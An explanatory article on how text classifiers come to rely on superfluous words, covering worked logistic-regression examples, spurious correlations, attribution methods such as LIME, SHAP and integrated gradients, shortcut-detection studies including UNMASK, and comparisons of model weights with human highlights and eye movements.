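# How people and machine classifiers weigh words differently, and why a superfluous word can decide a model's answer

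## How do people and machines sort texts, and when is a word superfluous?

Text classification means assigning a text to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts email into spam and everything else. A sentiment classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative, and a toxicity classifier separates abusive comments from harmless ones. Other systems identify a text's language or likely author. People also sort texts all the time, and they often choose the same class as a well-made classifier.

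A person and a classifier can give a text the same label because of different words. A person who calls a film review negative can usually point to the complaint in it. The classifier's output may depend on some other word, even one the person would call incidental, and then a trivial change of wording can reverse the output without changing the review's meaning. The simplest kind of classifier shows how this can happen, because every step of its calculation can be inspected.

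### Weights, and how training sets them

A programmer could write the sorting rules by hand. The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a rule that calls a text positive if it contains "love" and the word before it is not "don't". Such rules break easily because words modify one another in more ways than a programmer can list, and because texts change over time. Most classifiers therefore come from supervised machine learning. People collect many texts and give each one a label, which is its correct class. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. Before the model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words.

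A linear model holds one such number, a weight, for every word in its vocabulary. In the commonest version, logistic regression, the model multiplies the count of each word in the text by that word's weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here xᵢ is the count of word i, wᵢ its weight and b the bias. The logistic function then turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

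P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of zero gives 50%. Anything above that comes out as "positive", anything below as "negative".

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "lackluster performances" to illustrate how a sentiment classifier can go wrong. Suppose a model has a bias of 0 and these invented weights: −0.6 for "lackluster" and +1.1 for "performances". The sum is +0.5, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) is about 0.62, so the model gives the phrase a 62% probability of being positive, although a reader takes it as a complaint.

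A weight of +1.1 on a neutral noun looks like a blunder, but ordinary training can produce one. In logistic regression, training starts with all weights at zero and lowers a quantity called the loss, which for a single text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. One review in Jurafsky and Martin's chapter gets a 70% probability of being positive. If the review really is positive, the loss is 0.36; if it is negative, the loss is 1.2. After each text the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

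new wⱼ = old wⱼ + η(y − ŷ)xⱼ

The label y is 1 for positive and 0 for negative, ŷ is the probability the model gave, and η is the learning rate, a small constant. The error, y − ŷ, is the same for every word in the text, so the formula does not distinguish a word that expresses praise from the word next to it.

Chew and colleagues' training set has three positive sentences, which describe performances as "excellent", "strong and exquisite" and "stunning", and one negative sentence, "The movie was horrible." One round of training on these four sentences can be done by hand. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the corrections from all four added together, each positive sentence adds 0.05 to the bias and to the weight of each of its words, and the negative sentence subtracts 0.05. "Excellent", "exquisite" and "stunning" each end the round at 0.05, while "performances", which appears in all three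 positive sentences, ends at 0.15. "Lackluster" doesn't appear in the training set, so its weight stays at zero. The bias ends at 0.10, so after one round the model already misclassifies "lackluster performances" as positive, with a score of 0.25, or a probability of about 56%.

More data can correct this. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a single training step on a positive review that contains two negative words gives negative words a weight above zero, which they expect later negative reviews to lower. Reviews that complain about performances would likewise lower the weight of "performances". But if the critics in the collection mention performances mainly to praise them, there will be few such reviews, and the noun will keep much of the weight it gained from appearing with the adjectives.

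### Classifiers without a weight for each word

Adding up word weights ignores word order, and most current classifiers do something more elaborate. A fine-tuned language model starts as a neural network that developers have already trained on a lot of text, without labels for the task. The network converts a text into a list of numbers, its internal activations, and each word's contribution depends on the words around it. Developers add a small final layer, the classification head, which turns the activations into class probabilities, and then train the whole model on labelled examples. Much of the research on this subject uses the language models BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), which are tiny by present standards.

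To train a probe, developers run texts through the language model without changing it, collect the activations, and train a small classifier on them. This classifier is often the same logistic regression as above, with activations in place of word counts. Because its weights apply to activations rather than words, researchers can't look up what "performances" contributes. As with a fine-tuned model, they have to find out indirectly, for instance by removing the word and running the model again.

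People can also describe the classes to a large language model in ordinary language and ask it for a label. Jurafsky and Martin mention this approach but warn that these models often hallucinate and may be unable to explain why they chose a class. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models specialised for this kind of work. Each takes a written policy and a text to classify, and returns a verdict with the reasoning that led to it. A video game forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and revise it the next day without training a model.

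### What the reader knows and the model receives

That last approach resembles a human reader's, since people normally know what the class means before they judge a text. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) used online comments that human raters had judged for toxicity. The raters' definition of toxic included comments that were rude, disrespectful or offensive, or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion. Up to ten people judged each comment, and the share who found it toxic became its score.

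A model in training doesn't receive the definition, the raters' reasons, or their knowledge of how people behave in discussions. Wang and Culotta labeled sentences with scores of 0.7 and above "toxic" and those with scores of 0.5 and below "non-toxic", then trained their classifier on the sentences and labels. OpenAI describes its older safety classifiers similarly. People label the examples using a policy, and the classifier has to infer that policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If the unsafe examples also share a feature that the policy doesn't mention, the labels alone can't show that this feature isn't the rule.

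Labels do not always record a person's considered judgement of the text. Wang and Culotta gave each sentence in a set of Amazon Kindle book reviews the star rating of the whole review, so no one had judged the sentence itself. When they checked 500 of these labels by hand, 484 were right. The boundary of a class can also depend partly on the cut-offs researchers choose. Wang and Culotta's cut-offs would exclude a comment that six out of ten raters find toxic, whereas Chew and colleagues, working with a similar collection, count anything above 0.5 as toxic.

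Models that follow written instructions also depend on examples. OpenAI trained the internal tool behind its policy-reading models by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. The company acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can do better than a model that reasons from the policy text.

### Superfluous words and decisive words

A word is superfluous in a text if a careful reader would give the text the same class with the word removed or replaced. A word is decisive if removing or replacing it changes the class that the model gives. Superfluity is a fact about readers, and one establishes it by asking them. Decisiveness is a fact about one particular model, and one establishes it by running that model. Neither settles the other, as the invented weights make plain:

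| Text | Careful reader | Model with the invented weights |
|---|---|---|
| lackluster performances | negative | positive (62%) |
| lackluster | negative | negative (35% positive) |
| performances | no verdict | positive (75%) |

Removing "performances" doesn't change the reader's verdict but flips the model's answer, so the word is superfluous to the reader and decisive for the model. Removing "lackluster" leaves the reader with nothing to judge by, but the model still answers "positive", with more confidence than before.

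Whether a word decides the model's answer depends on the rest of the text as well as on the word's weight. If the phrase is "dreary, lackluster performances" and "dreary" has an invented weight of −0.9, the sum is −0.4. The model now answers "negative" with or without "performances", whose weight is still +1.1. In "excellent performances", the same weight pushes the model towards the right answer. Wang and Culotta point out that such correlations often don't reduce measured accuracy, because the test texts usually come from the same source as the training texts and contain the same correlations. A classifier can therefore score well for a long time before anyone finds a text that it gets wrong because of such a weight.

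A word can also be superfluous in one text but not in another. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes this more formally with two probabilities. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that the text's correct class would change if another word that fits the context replaced the word. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text of a different class would change that text's class to the first text's class. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", both probabilities are low for the director's name, because another name would leave the sentence positive and adding "Spielberg" to a negative review would not make the review positive. In these terms, a word is superfluous in a text if its probability of necessity there is close to zero.

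The word "not", by contrast, can be necessary. Joshi and colleagues give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The first sentence says that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the second is "The differential will not grow." The two contradict each other, but they wouldn't if "not" were removed. The word is still far from sufficient, since many sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything. It can also be superfluous. "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" contradicts "The woman was happy" because of the word "angrily", regardless of what she said about whether something would work. Similarly, a film's title can be necessary in some reviews. In "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", the verdict depends on which film the reviewer names.

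### Genuine and spurious words

Researchers also sort words by their link to a class across many texts. Wang and Culotta call this link genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the choice of class. A spurious link holds in the data but is not part of what the class means. They trained a logistic regression on sentences from film reviews and examined the words with the largest weights. "Masterpiece" and "enjoyable" counted towards the positive class, but so did "Spielberg" and "animated". On the negative side, the name of Steven Seagal, an actor known for martial-arts films, had a larger weight than "failure". They sorted 264 strongly weighted words from this dataset by hand and found that 90, about a third, were spurious. Two annotators judged each word, with raw agreement of around 96%, and most disagreements involved slang and abbreviations.

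Agreement that high suggests that people share a firm sense of which words belong to the meaning of a class. But it applies to words judged one at a time, without context. Chew and colleagues' human annotators put "not" among the spurious words of a film-review dataset. Joshi and colleagues would object that even an ideal reader has to use "not", and that a model goes wrong only when it relies on the word without regard to the words around it. Both positions are reasonable, but they use "spurious" in different senses. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that researchers often use the term without formally defining it, and discusses a much stricter view, on which every simple correlation between a single input feature and a label is spurious. By that standard "excellent" is suspect too, so the stricter view does little to help distinguish it from "performances".

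A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut when a model trained on that data uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of "never" in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. The odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when it contains "never" as when it does not. That figure reflects how people wrote the sentences and does not show whether a BERT model trained on them relies on the word. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore edited suspect patterns out of the texts while preserving the meaning, and measured whether the model's probability for the associated class fell. BERT depended on nine of ten such patterns, and RoBERTa, trained on the same pairs, on six. On film reviews, the same procedure found no pattern that the models used, so a correlation like the one between "performances" and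 praise can exist in the training data without becoming a shortcut.

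## How can one tell which word decided a model's answer?

The most direct way to find out whether a model depends on a word is to delete the word and run the model again, a method researchers call leave-one-out. Under the invented weights, deleting "performances" from "lackluster performances" lowers the probability that the phrase is positive from 62% to 35%, so that word decided the answer.

Leave-one-out needs only one extra run per word and no access to the inside of the model, but it misses words that can each support the answer alone. Suppose the phrase is "excellent performances" and "excellent" has an invented weight of +1.5. Deleting either word leaves a positive sum, so neither is decisive, even though the model bases its answer on these two words alone. Neural networks can hide a word's influence in a similar way, because their redundant internal pathways can preserve a prediction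 after an important word is deleted (Mihaila, 2026, *Learning to Explain*).

### Deleting words in combination

Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, get around this by deleting many different combinations of words. LIME makes copies of a text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a small linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the words that remain. The fitting minimises this quantity:

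Σᵢ π(zᵢ) · (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ′))²

Here zᵢ is a copy of the text, zᵢ′ is a row of ones and zeros recording which words remain in that copy, f is the classifier's probability, and g is the linear model's prediction. The factor π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's weights are the attribution scores, estimates of how much each word contributed.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. A word's score is how much adding it changes the output, averaged over every order in which the words could be added. In the example, the empty text has a probability of 50%. "Performances" adds 25 points if it comes first and 27 if it follows "lackluster", so its score is about +26. The score for "lackluster" is about −14. The two scores add up to 12 points, the difference between 50% for the empty text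 and 62% for the full phrase. LIME would give the same scores here if all four versions of the phrase counted equally. A text of twenty words has over a million versions, so in practice programs try only a sample.

All these deletions produce text that nobody would write. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which becomes "movie bad". The classifier learned from natural sentences, so its output for a fragment may be a poor guide to how it handles the original. *LIME-LLM* therefore uses a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill the gaps. The model writes 20 fluent versions of each text, keeping some words unchanged and replacing the others. Half of the replacements are meant to preserve the predicted class, and half to push the text towards another class.

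Mihaila and colleagues then checked whether the resulting scores ranked the words that people had highlighted above the rest, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For film-review sentences, ordinary LIME reached 0.51 and the fluent version 0.68. For hateful and offensive posts, the figures were 0.34 and 0.63. These gains don't show that the fluent version is better at finding shortcuts, because human highlights are the wrong standard for that. A person would highlight "lackluster" in "lackluster performances", so a method that correctly identified "performances" as the word behind the classifier's answer would score lower. The test also used only 150 texts, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly, so it excluded the errors a shortcut would cause.

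Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, call an explanation plausible if it makes sense to a person and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output. If a weather model based its forecasts on the anger of a thunder god, an explanation that mentioned the god would be faithful but not plausible, and the model's designers would badly need it. When people must be able to understand an explanation, Mihaila prefers to judge it against the words that people highlight, partly because tests that delete words also have faults. That is reasonable for some purposes, but someone who suspects that a model is using a shortcut needs a faithful explanation.

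### Looking inside the network

Other methods use the network's internal calculations. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a gradient measures how much the output would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. Researchers reduce the token's gradient to a single score. They can take its length, which ignores direction, or multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the embedding and add up the results, which gives a score that can be positive or negative.

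Gradients have a weakness when a model is nearly certain. The logistic curve is almost flat near 0% and 100%, so a small change to any word hardly moves the probability, even if that word made the model certain in the first place. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline that stands for missing information, such as a row of zeros or the placeholder that BERT uses for a hidden word. It moves from the baseline to the real text in m equal steps and averages the gradients along the way:

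scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b))

In this formula, xᵢ is the embedding of token i, bᵢ is its baseline, ∇ᵢ f is the gradient of the output with respect to that token, and k runs from 1 to m. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. With word counts in place of embeddings and the empty phrase as the baseline, "performances" gets about +27 points and "lackluster" about −15, which again add up to 12.

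The methods agree on this example because the model is so simple, but on BERT they can contradict one another. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four of them to one film-review sentence that mentions Eastwood. The length of the gradient made the name the most important token, gradient times embedding and LIME both gave it the lowest score, and integrated gradients put it somewhere in the middle. A developer checking whether the model relied on famous names could have found support for either answer.

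Attention weights are a more convenient place to look, because the network already computes them. In each layer of a model like BERT, the new representation of a token is a mixture of the representations of all the tokens, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mixture. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace dispute that a large weight on a word shows that the word mattered. They argue that one can often substitute very different attention weights and get the same prediction.

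Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted that such alternative weights exist but found them less common than others had claimed. They also proposed four tests for whether attention explains a given model, and the results varied by task and dataset. They pointed out that the representation at one word's position can include information from other words by the time the network applies its attention weights. The representation at "movie" may be only 80% "movie", with the other 20% coming from "the" and "good", so a high weight there partly belongs to "good". Attention may be worth checking once someone has tested it for the model and task in question, but a weight alone doesn't show what the model would have answered without the word.

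### How people read coloured words

Most tools show attribution scores as colours behind the words, which introduces further errors. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed 100 people Wikipedia sentences with each word coloured by its supposed importance to a model. Participants rated how important one specified word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The colours were random in one experiment and came from SHAP in another.

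People's ratings of a word's importance depended not only on its colour but also on its length, capitalisation and grammatical role, and on how many sentences they had already rated. Neighbouring words had an effect too. With random colours, a strongly coloured "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, because the two form a phrase, while a strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With SHAP scores, the influence within phrases came instead from the word on the right. Jacovi and colleagues claim only to have proved that such distortions exist in one common setting. One can avoid using colours by stating that the probability falls to 35% without "performances".

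### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

To judge whether an attribution method is faithful, one has to know what the model uses. Bastings and colleagues therefore planted shortcuts in the training data. They invented tokens that appear in no real text, inserted them into copies of training examples, and labeled each copy according to its planted tokens. These copies made the training set 20% larger. In the simplest version, a single token determined the class. In one harder version, a token counted only if a second one was also present, and in another, the order of two tokens determined the class.

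They then tested every model on texts where only the planted tokens could reveal the label. Models trained with the planted examples got at least 99.7% of these right, while models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. The first group must therefore have used the planted tokens, so a faithful method should rank those tokens highest.

The table gives the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, as a range across two sets of film reviews and one set of Wikipedia comments. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text token by token. The figures for integrated gradients and LIME come from settings that did comparatively well.

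| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient times embedding | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

No method did well in every test. The length of the gradient found almost every planted token in BERT, but in the LSTM it typically found only one token of a pair. Gradient times embedding was perfect on single tokens in the LSTM but poor in BERT. Settings also mattered. On short film-review sentences, integrated gradients found the single token in BERT 71% of the time when the baseline was the hidden-word placeholder, but only 29% when it was zeros. Using ten times as many steps helped little. LIME found the single token in 67%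 of the Wikipedia comments with 100 copies of each text, and in 98% with 1,000.

Bastings and colleagues recommend using the length of the gradient for BERT when a developer suspects a simple combination of words. But the length has no sign, so it could flag both words in "lackluster performances" without showing which one pushes the answer towards "positive". The planted tokens are also easier to find than a real shortcut, because they determine the class completely, whereas a word like "performances" only shifts the odds. Each result also comes from a single training run. The test is more useful for ruling out methods than for confirming that they work, because a method that misses a planted token is unlikely to do better with a subtler one.

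### Searching for shortcuts nobody planted

Developers of a real classifier don't know in advance which patterns to look for. UNMASK, the system that produced the earlier results on "never", proposes the patterns itself and then checks whether a model uses them. Ravuru and Srivastava built it in four stages.

It begins by giving the language model GPT-4o batches of training examples without their labels. GPT-4o proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for instance by checking whether the second sentence contains a word from a list of negations. For MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, 5,000 examples yielded 625 candidate patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

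UNMASK next checks whether a class is more common when a pattern is present. It keeps the pattern if the odds ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant, and if the same holds in examples set aside for this check. It then ranks the remaining patterns by a combination of strength, frequency and precision, and keeps the top ten.

The classifier under test is first used in the third stage. UNMASK starts with a quick check on texts where the pattern points to the wrong class, to see whether the classifier chooses that class more often than it does when the pattern is absent. It then uses counterfactual edits, which are small changes that remove the pattern without changing the correct label. GPT-4o writes the edits, the pattern's own code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new text without access to the original label. A pattern counts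 as used if removing it lowers the probability of its associated class by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. In the last stage, the patterns are used to help retrain the classifier.

One of the edits concerns temples in Nepal. The first sentence says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form. The second originally said that neither may, "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, the temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". The sentences still contradict each other, but the code no longer detects a negation, partly because its list of negations includes "can't" but not "cannot". When an edit leaves a negation in place like this, the measured effect may be too small.

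These are the ten MNLI patterns, with the number of edited pairs behind each result:

| Pattern | Associated class | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average fall (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | follows | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | both |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words in common | follows | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 | both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words in common | follows | 3.08 | 141 | 11.4 | both |
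| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | neither | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | both |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | contradicts | 5.58 | 152 | 8.6 | both |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradicts | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are", then "no" or "none" | contradicts | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
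| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | contradicts | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | neither model |

The last row has the highest odds ratio, and Ravuru and Srivastava take it as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not become a shortcut. But the test used only 27 edited pairs, and the average fall of 7.4 points is close to the 7.9 points for negation, which was confirmed on 421 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that they had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw, though they still think it more likely that the models don't use the pattern. For BERT, at least, whether the model uses it is still an open question.

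The row for "there is" followed by "no" is better evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's claim. Its odds ratio is 5.39. Across 78 edited pairs, RoBERTa's probability barely changed, while BERT's clearly fell.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages on RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. When a request involved personal information, a refusal phrase in the reply had an odds ratio of 161 in favour of the preferred answer. They tested no model on this collection, so the ratio describes only the data.

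On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, both models used all ten patterns, and the effects were much larger. Removing words for religious, ethnic or sexual groups lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points on average, and removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered it by 67. These figures overstate the effect of each pattern alone, because GPT-4o removed all the patterns it could from a comment at once. If a comment contained both an insult and the name of a religion, the whole drop in probability counted towards both patterns. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, every pattern except interjections still passed on BERT.

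Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this overlap, and also that an edit can't hold everything else in a text constant. A human reviewer who checked 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the correct label. UNMASK is also limited to patterns that a line of code can detect, so it would miss a classifier's reliance on a comment's topic or style.

The patterns did help with retraining. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words, and the best retraining method raised BERT's accuracy on it from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only the final layer, on examples they had balanced using the patterns. They measured accuracy on the combination of label and mentioned identity that the classifier handles worst. This worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for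 RoBERTa, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with groups labelled by hand.

It is less clear how much the third stage contributed to these gains. Leaving out the pattern that had failed the stricter test raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The choice of candidates seems to have mattered more, though not consistently. A list of the single words most closely tied to toxicity, all of them insults, gave 64.8% with the same retraining method. With a different method, that list did better than UNMASK's patterns, 69.3% to 66.0%.

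### Why no sentiment word counted as a shortcut

UNMASK also found ten patterns in each of two film-review collections, SST-2 (short sentences) and IMDB (longer reviews). Each pattern was a list of evaluative words or phrases, such as "bad", "worst" and "excellent". Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test on BERT, and none of those counted as used by the model. The average change in probability was 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because reviews express the label through evaluative words.

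That is a good reason not to call the words spurious, but it doesn't explain why the probability hardly moved. A classifier that recognises complaints by the word "terrible" depends on that word, whether or not it belongs to the meaning of the class. The likelier explanation is that each edit had to preserve the label. If GPT-4o removes "terrible" from a negative review, other words must express the complaint, and BERT can recognise those too. The test therefore shows that BERT doesn't need one particular list of words when the rest of the review conveys the same opinion, but it can't show that BERT ignores those words.

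Another of Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments suggests that the models do use these correlations, although the paper says at one point that they have learned to ignore them. When Ravuru and Srivastava used a method called LEACE to erase the information associated with the eight IMDB patterns from BERT's internal activations, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. They point out that the erasure removed more than the individual words, but a model that didn't use those words would probably not have lost so much accuracy.

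The insults in CivilComments make the result harder to interpret. "Idiot" expresses toxicity much as "terrible" expresses a bad opinion, yet insults produced the largest effect. BERT may be poor at recognising toxic comments that contain no insult, or the edited comments may have been milder than the originals, though still toxic. The human reviewer agreed with the label in 49 of the 50 edited comments checked, but the label "toxic" doesn't show how toxic a comment is.

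Deleting "performances" should hardly ever change the correct label, since the noun is superfluous to a reader, so the deletion is already a counterfactual edit of the kind UNMASK requires. But none of the thirteen patterns tested on film reviews was a neutral noun or a director's name, so the result does not show whether BERT uses such words.

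## Do people and models rely on the same words?

Removing a word and running the model again shows whether the model's answer depends on that word. It is harder to find out which words readers depend on. Researchers have asked people to highlight the words behind their judgement, recorded where readers' eyes rest, and given people only the few words that a model needs. On short reviews, where a handful of words state the opinion, people and models largely favour the same words. They overlap less on longer texts and in subtler judgements. The overlap is also a poor guide to accuracy, because a model whose weights differ greatly from a reader's highlights can be right almost as often as one whose weights match them closely.

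### Highlighted words in Yelp reviews

For *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020) collected highlights for 5,000 Yelp reviews. Three online workers read each review, decided whether it was positive, negative or neither, and then reread it to mark the words that indicated that sentiment. In a pilot study that suggested this order, eight people's highlights agreed slightly more when they finished reading before marking anything (73% against 69%).

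Sen and colleagues trained three neural networks to distinguish one- and two-star reviews from four- and five-star reviews. Two were LSTMs with an attention layer, which gives each word a share of the total weight. One processed each review only from left to right, while the other worked in both directions, so its representation of a word also reflected the words after it. The third network selected some of the words in a review, then classified the review from those alone.

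The measure of overlap was AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen highlighted word has a higher weight than a randomly chosen unmarked word, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect agreement is 1. For two people, one person's highlights replace the weights. Suppose one reader marks 10 words of a 50-word review, another marks 12, and they share six. The second reader marked 60% of the first reader's words and left 85% of the others unmarked, so the AUC is (0.60 + 0.85) / 2, or about 0.73. Pairs of people in the study typically had about the same AUC.

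| Comparison | 50-word reviews | 100-word reviews | 200-word reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.73–0.75 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Two-directional network and one person | 0.69–0.70 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.61 |
| Two-directional network and the words all three people chose | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| One-directional network and one person | 0.57–0.59 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.60 |
| Word-selecting network and one person | 0.62–0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51–0.52 |

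On short reviews, the two-directional network's word weights matched a person's highlights almost as well as another person's highlights did. The comparison slightly favours the network because its weights rank every word, while highlights only divide words into two groups, and a finer ranking usually gets a higher AUC. As reviews grew from 50 to 200 words, agreement between people fell by about 0.04 and the network's agreement with them by about 0.08.

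The two-directional network and the people also chose similar kinds of words. In the 50-word reviews, nouns made up 38% of the words that all three people marked and 37% of the network's top words, and adjectives made up 24% and 23%. The network chose past-tense verbs more often than people did (6% against less than 1%) and adverbs less often (9% against 13%).

The one-directional network is the odd case because its overlap with people was not far above chance, even though it classified 91% of the short reviews correctly, against 93% for the two-directional network and 96% for people. In negative reviews, its top words included 2.28 times as many words from a standard list of positive words as from the matching negative list. The ratio was 0.20 for people and 0.19 for the two-directional network.

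The network seems to recognise complaints by the positive words in them, but attention weights alone can't establish that. In "the food was not good", for instance, a high weight on "good" could also carry information from the "not" before it. Sen and colleagues didn't delete the positive words to test whether the network relies on them.

### Politeness, joy and guilt

Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021), in *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?*, compared the words that people and BERT rely on to judge sentiment, politeness, offensiveness and five emotions. They hired 622 people to judge 500 texts. Three people judged whether each text had a given style and highlighted the words that made them think so. To score how much each word mattered to BERT, the researchers used a variant of integrated gradients rather than attention. They then correlated the human scores with BERT's across the whole vocabulary.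 The highest correlations were 0.29 for joy and 0.27 for sentiment, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

The words with the largest differences in rank give an idea of what each side overweighted, relative to the other:

| Style | High for both | High for people, low for BERT | High for BERT, low for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | lovely, delightful | thank, good, hilarious | scenes, hi, disappointed |
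| Positive sentiment | delightful, excited | fun, best, deftly | wow, absolutely, shocking |
| Joy | excited, great | smile, congrats, performances | movies, documentary, baseball |

Several of BERT's words name a topic rather than a feeling, which Hayati and colleagues attribute to biased training data. If joyful tweets often mention baseball, "baseball" can gain weight, just as "performances" did in the first example. But "performances" is in the column for people here, so people highlight neutral nouns too. People also marked "charming" as offensive, perhaps because they recognized sarcasm that BERT missed.

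These lists contain the most extreme disagreements, and scores for rare words are noisy. Hayati and colleagues tested the lists by assigning a style to any text that contained at least one of that style's top words. The human list worked better for most styles, but BERT's worked better for fear, impoliteness and negative sentiment, partly because topic words such as "facebook" and "theatre" also appeared in the test data for fear.

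*Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (Kreiss, Wang and Potts, 2020) studies a judgement that has no correct label. At least five people read each of 1,821 short crime reports, used a slider to rate how likely the main suspect was to be guilty, and highlighted the text that explained their rating. They did the same for how strongly the writer believed in the suspect's guilt. Readers gave a lot of weight to "allegedly", "accused" and "said", which signal how far the writer vouches for a claim. They seldom highlighted words such as "newsletter" and "shutterstock", which belong to the web page rather than the story.

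Kreiss and colleagues trained BERT to predict the ratings and used integrated gradients to calculate each word's attribution score. Words that people highlighted more often than chance tended to get higher scores. Beyond that, a word's score was almost unrelated to how often people highlighted it (a correlation of 0.07). The analysis shows only that the two sets of weights differ, because it doesn't identify words that mattered more to the model than to readers.

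Even that result needs some caution, because the model had not learned the task well. Models of this kind, when trained without the highlights, had a squared error only 5% to 13% lower than always guessing the average rating. The attribution scores of a model that predicts this poorly may be mostly noise. Adding the highlights to the training data reduced the error further, so they probably contained information that the model had not learned from the ratings alone.

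### What eye movements can show

People who highlight words have to work out what their reasons were. Eye-tracking avoids this by recording how long a reader's eyes rest on each word.

Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?*, compared these times with the attention weights of a small sentiment classifier. In 400 film-review sentences read by 12 people, about half of the classifier's top four words were also among the readers' top four. In a second collection of 392 texts with seven readers, the figure was about 40%. Both the readers and the classifier favoured adjectives. Readers favoured adverbs more than the classifier did in the first collection and less in the second.

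Such overlap can arise even when people and models don't share a reason for the verdict. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) traced BERT's attention through its layers on the same film-review sentences. This measure correlated with reading times at around 0.6. Word rarity in English correlated slightly more strongly, although it contains no information about opinions. Fine-tuning BERT on sentiment didn't bring its attention any closer to human gaze.

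The readers' task changed their reading times only moderately. For 48 sentences that people read both normally and while looking for a particular relationship, the two sets of reading times correlated at 0.72. Brandl and colleagues also gave a fine-tuned BERT the words of each sentence one at a time, starting with those ranked highest by another measure, such as human gaze or a simple network trained from scratch. The simple networks ranked the words that BERT needed near the top more reliably than human gaze did, even though their rankings resembled gaze less. A close match with gaze is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the words that determine the class.

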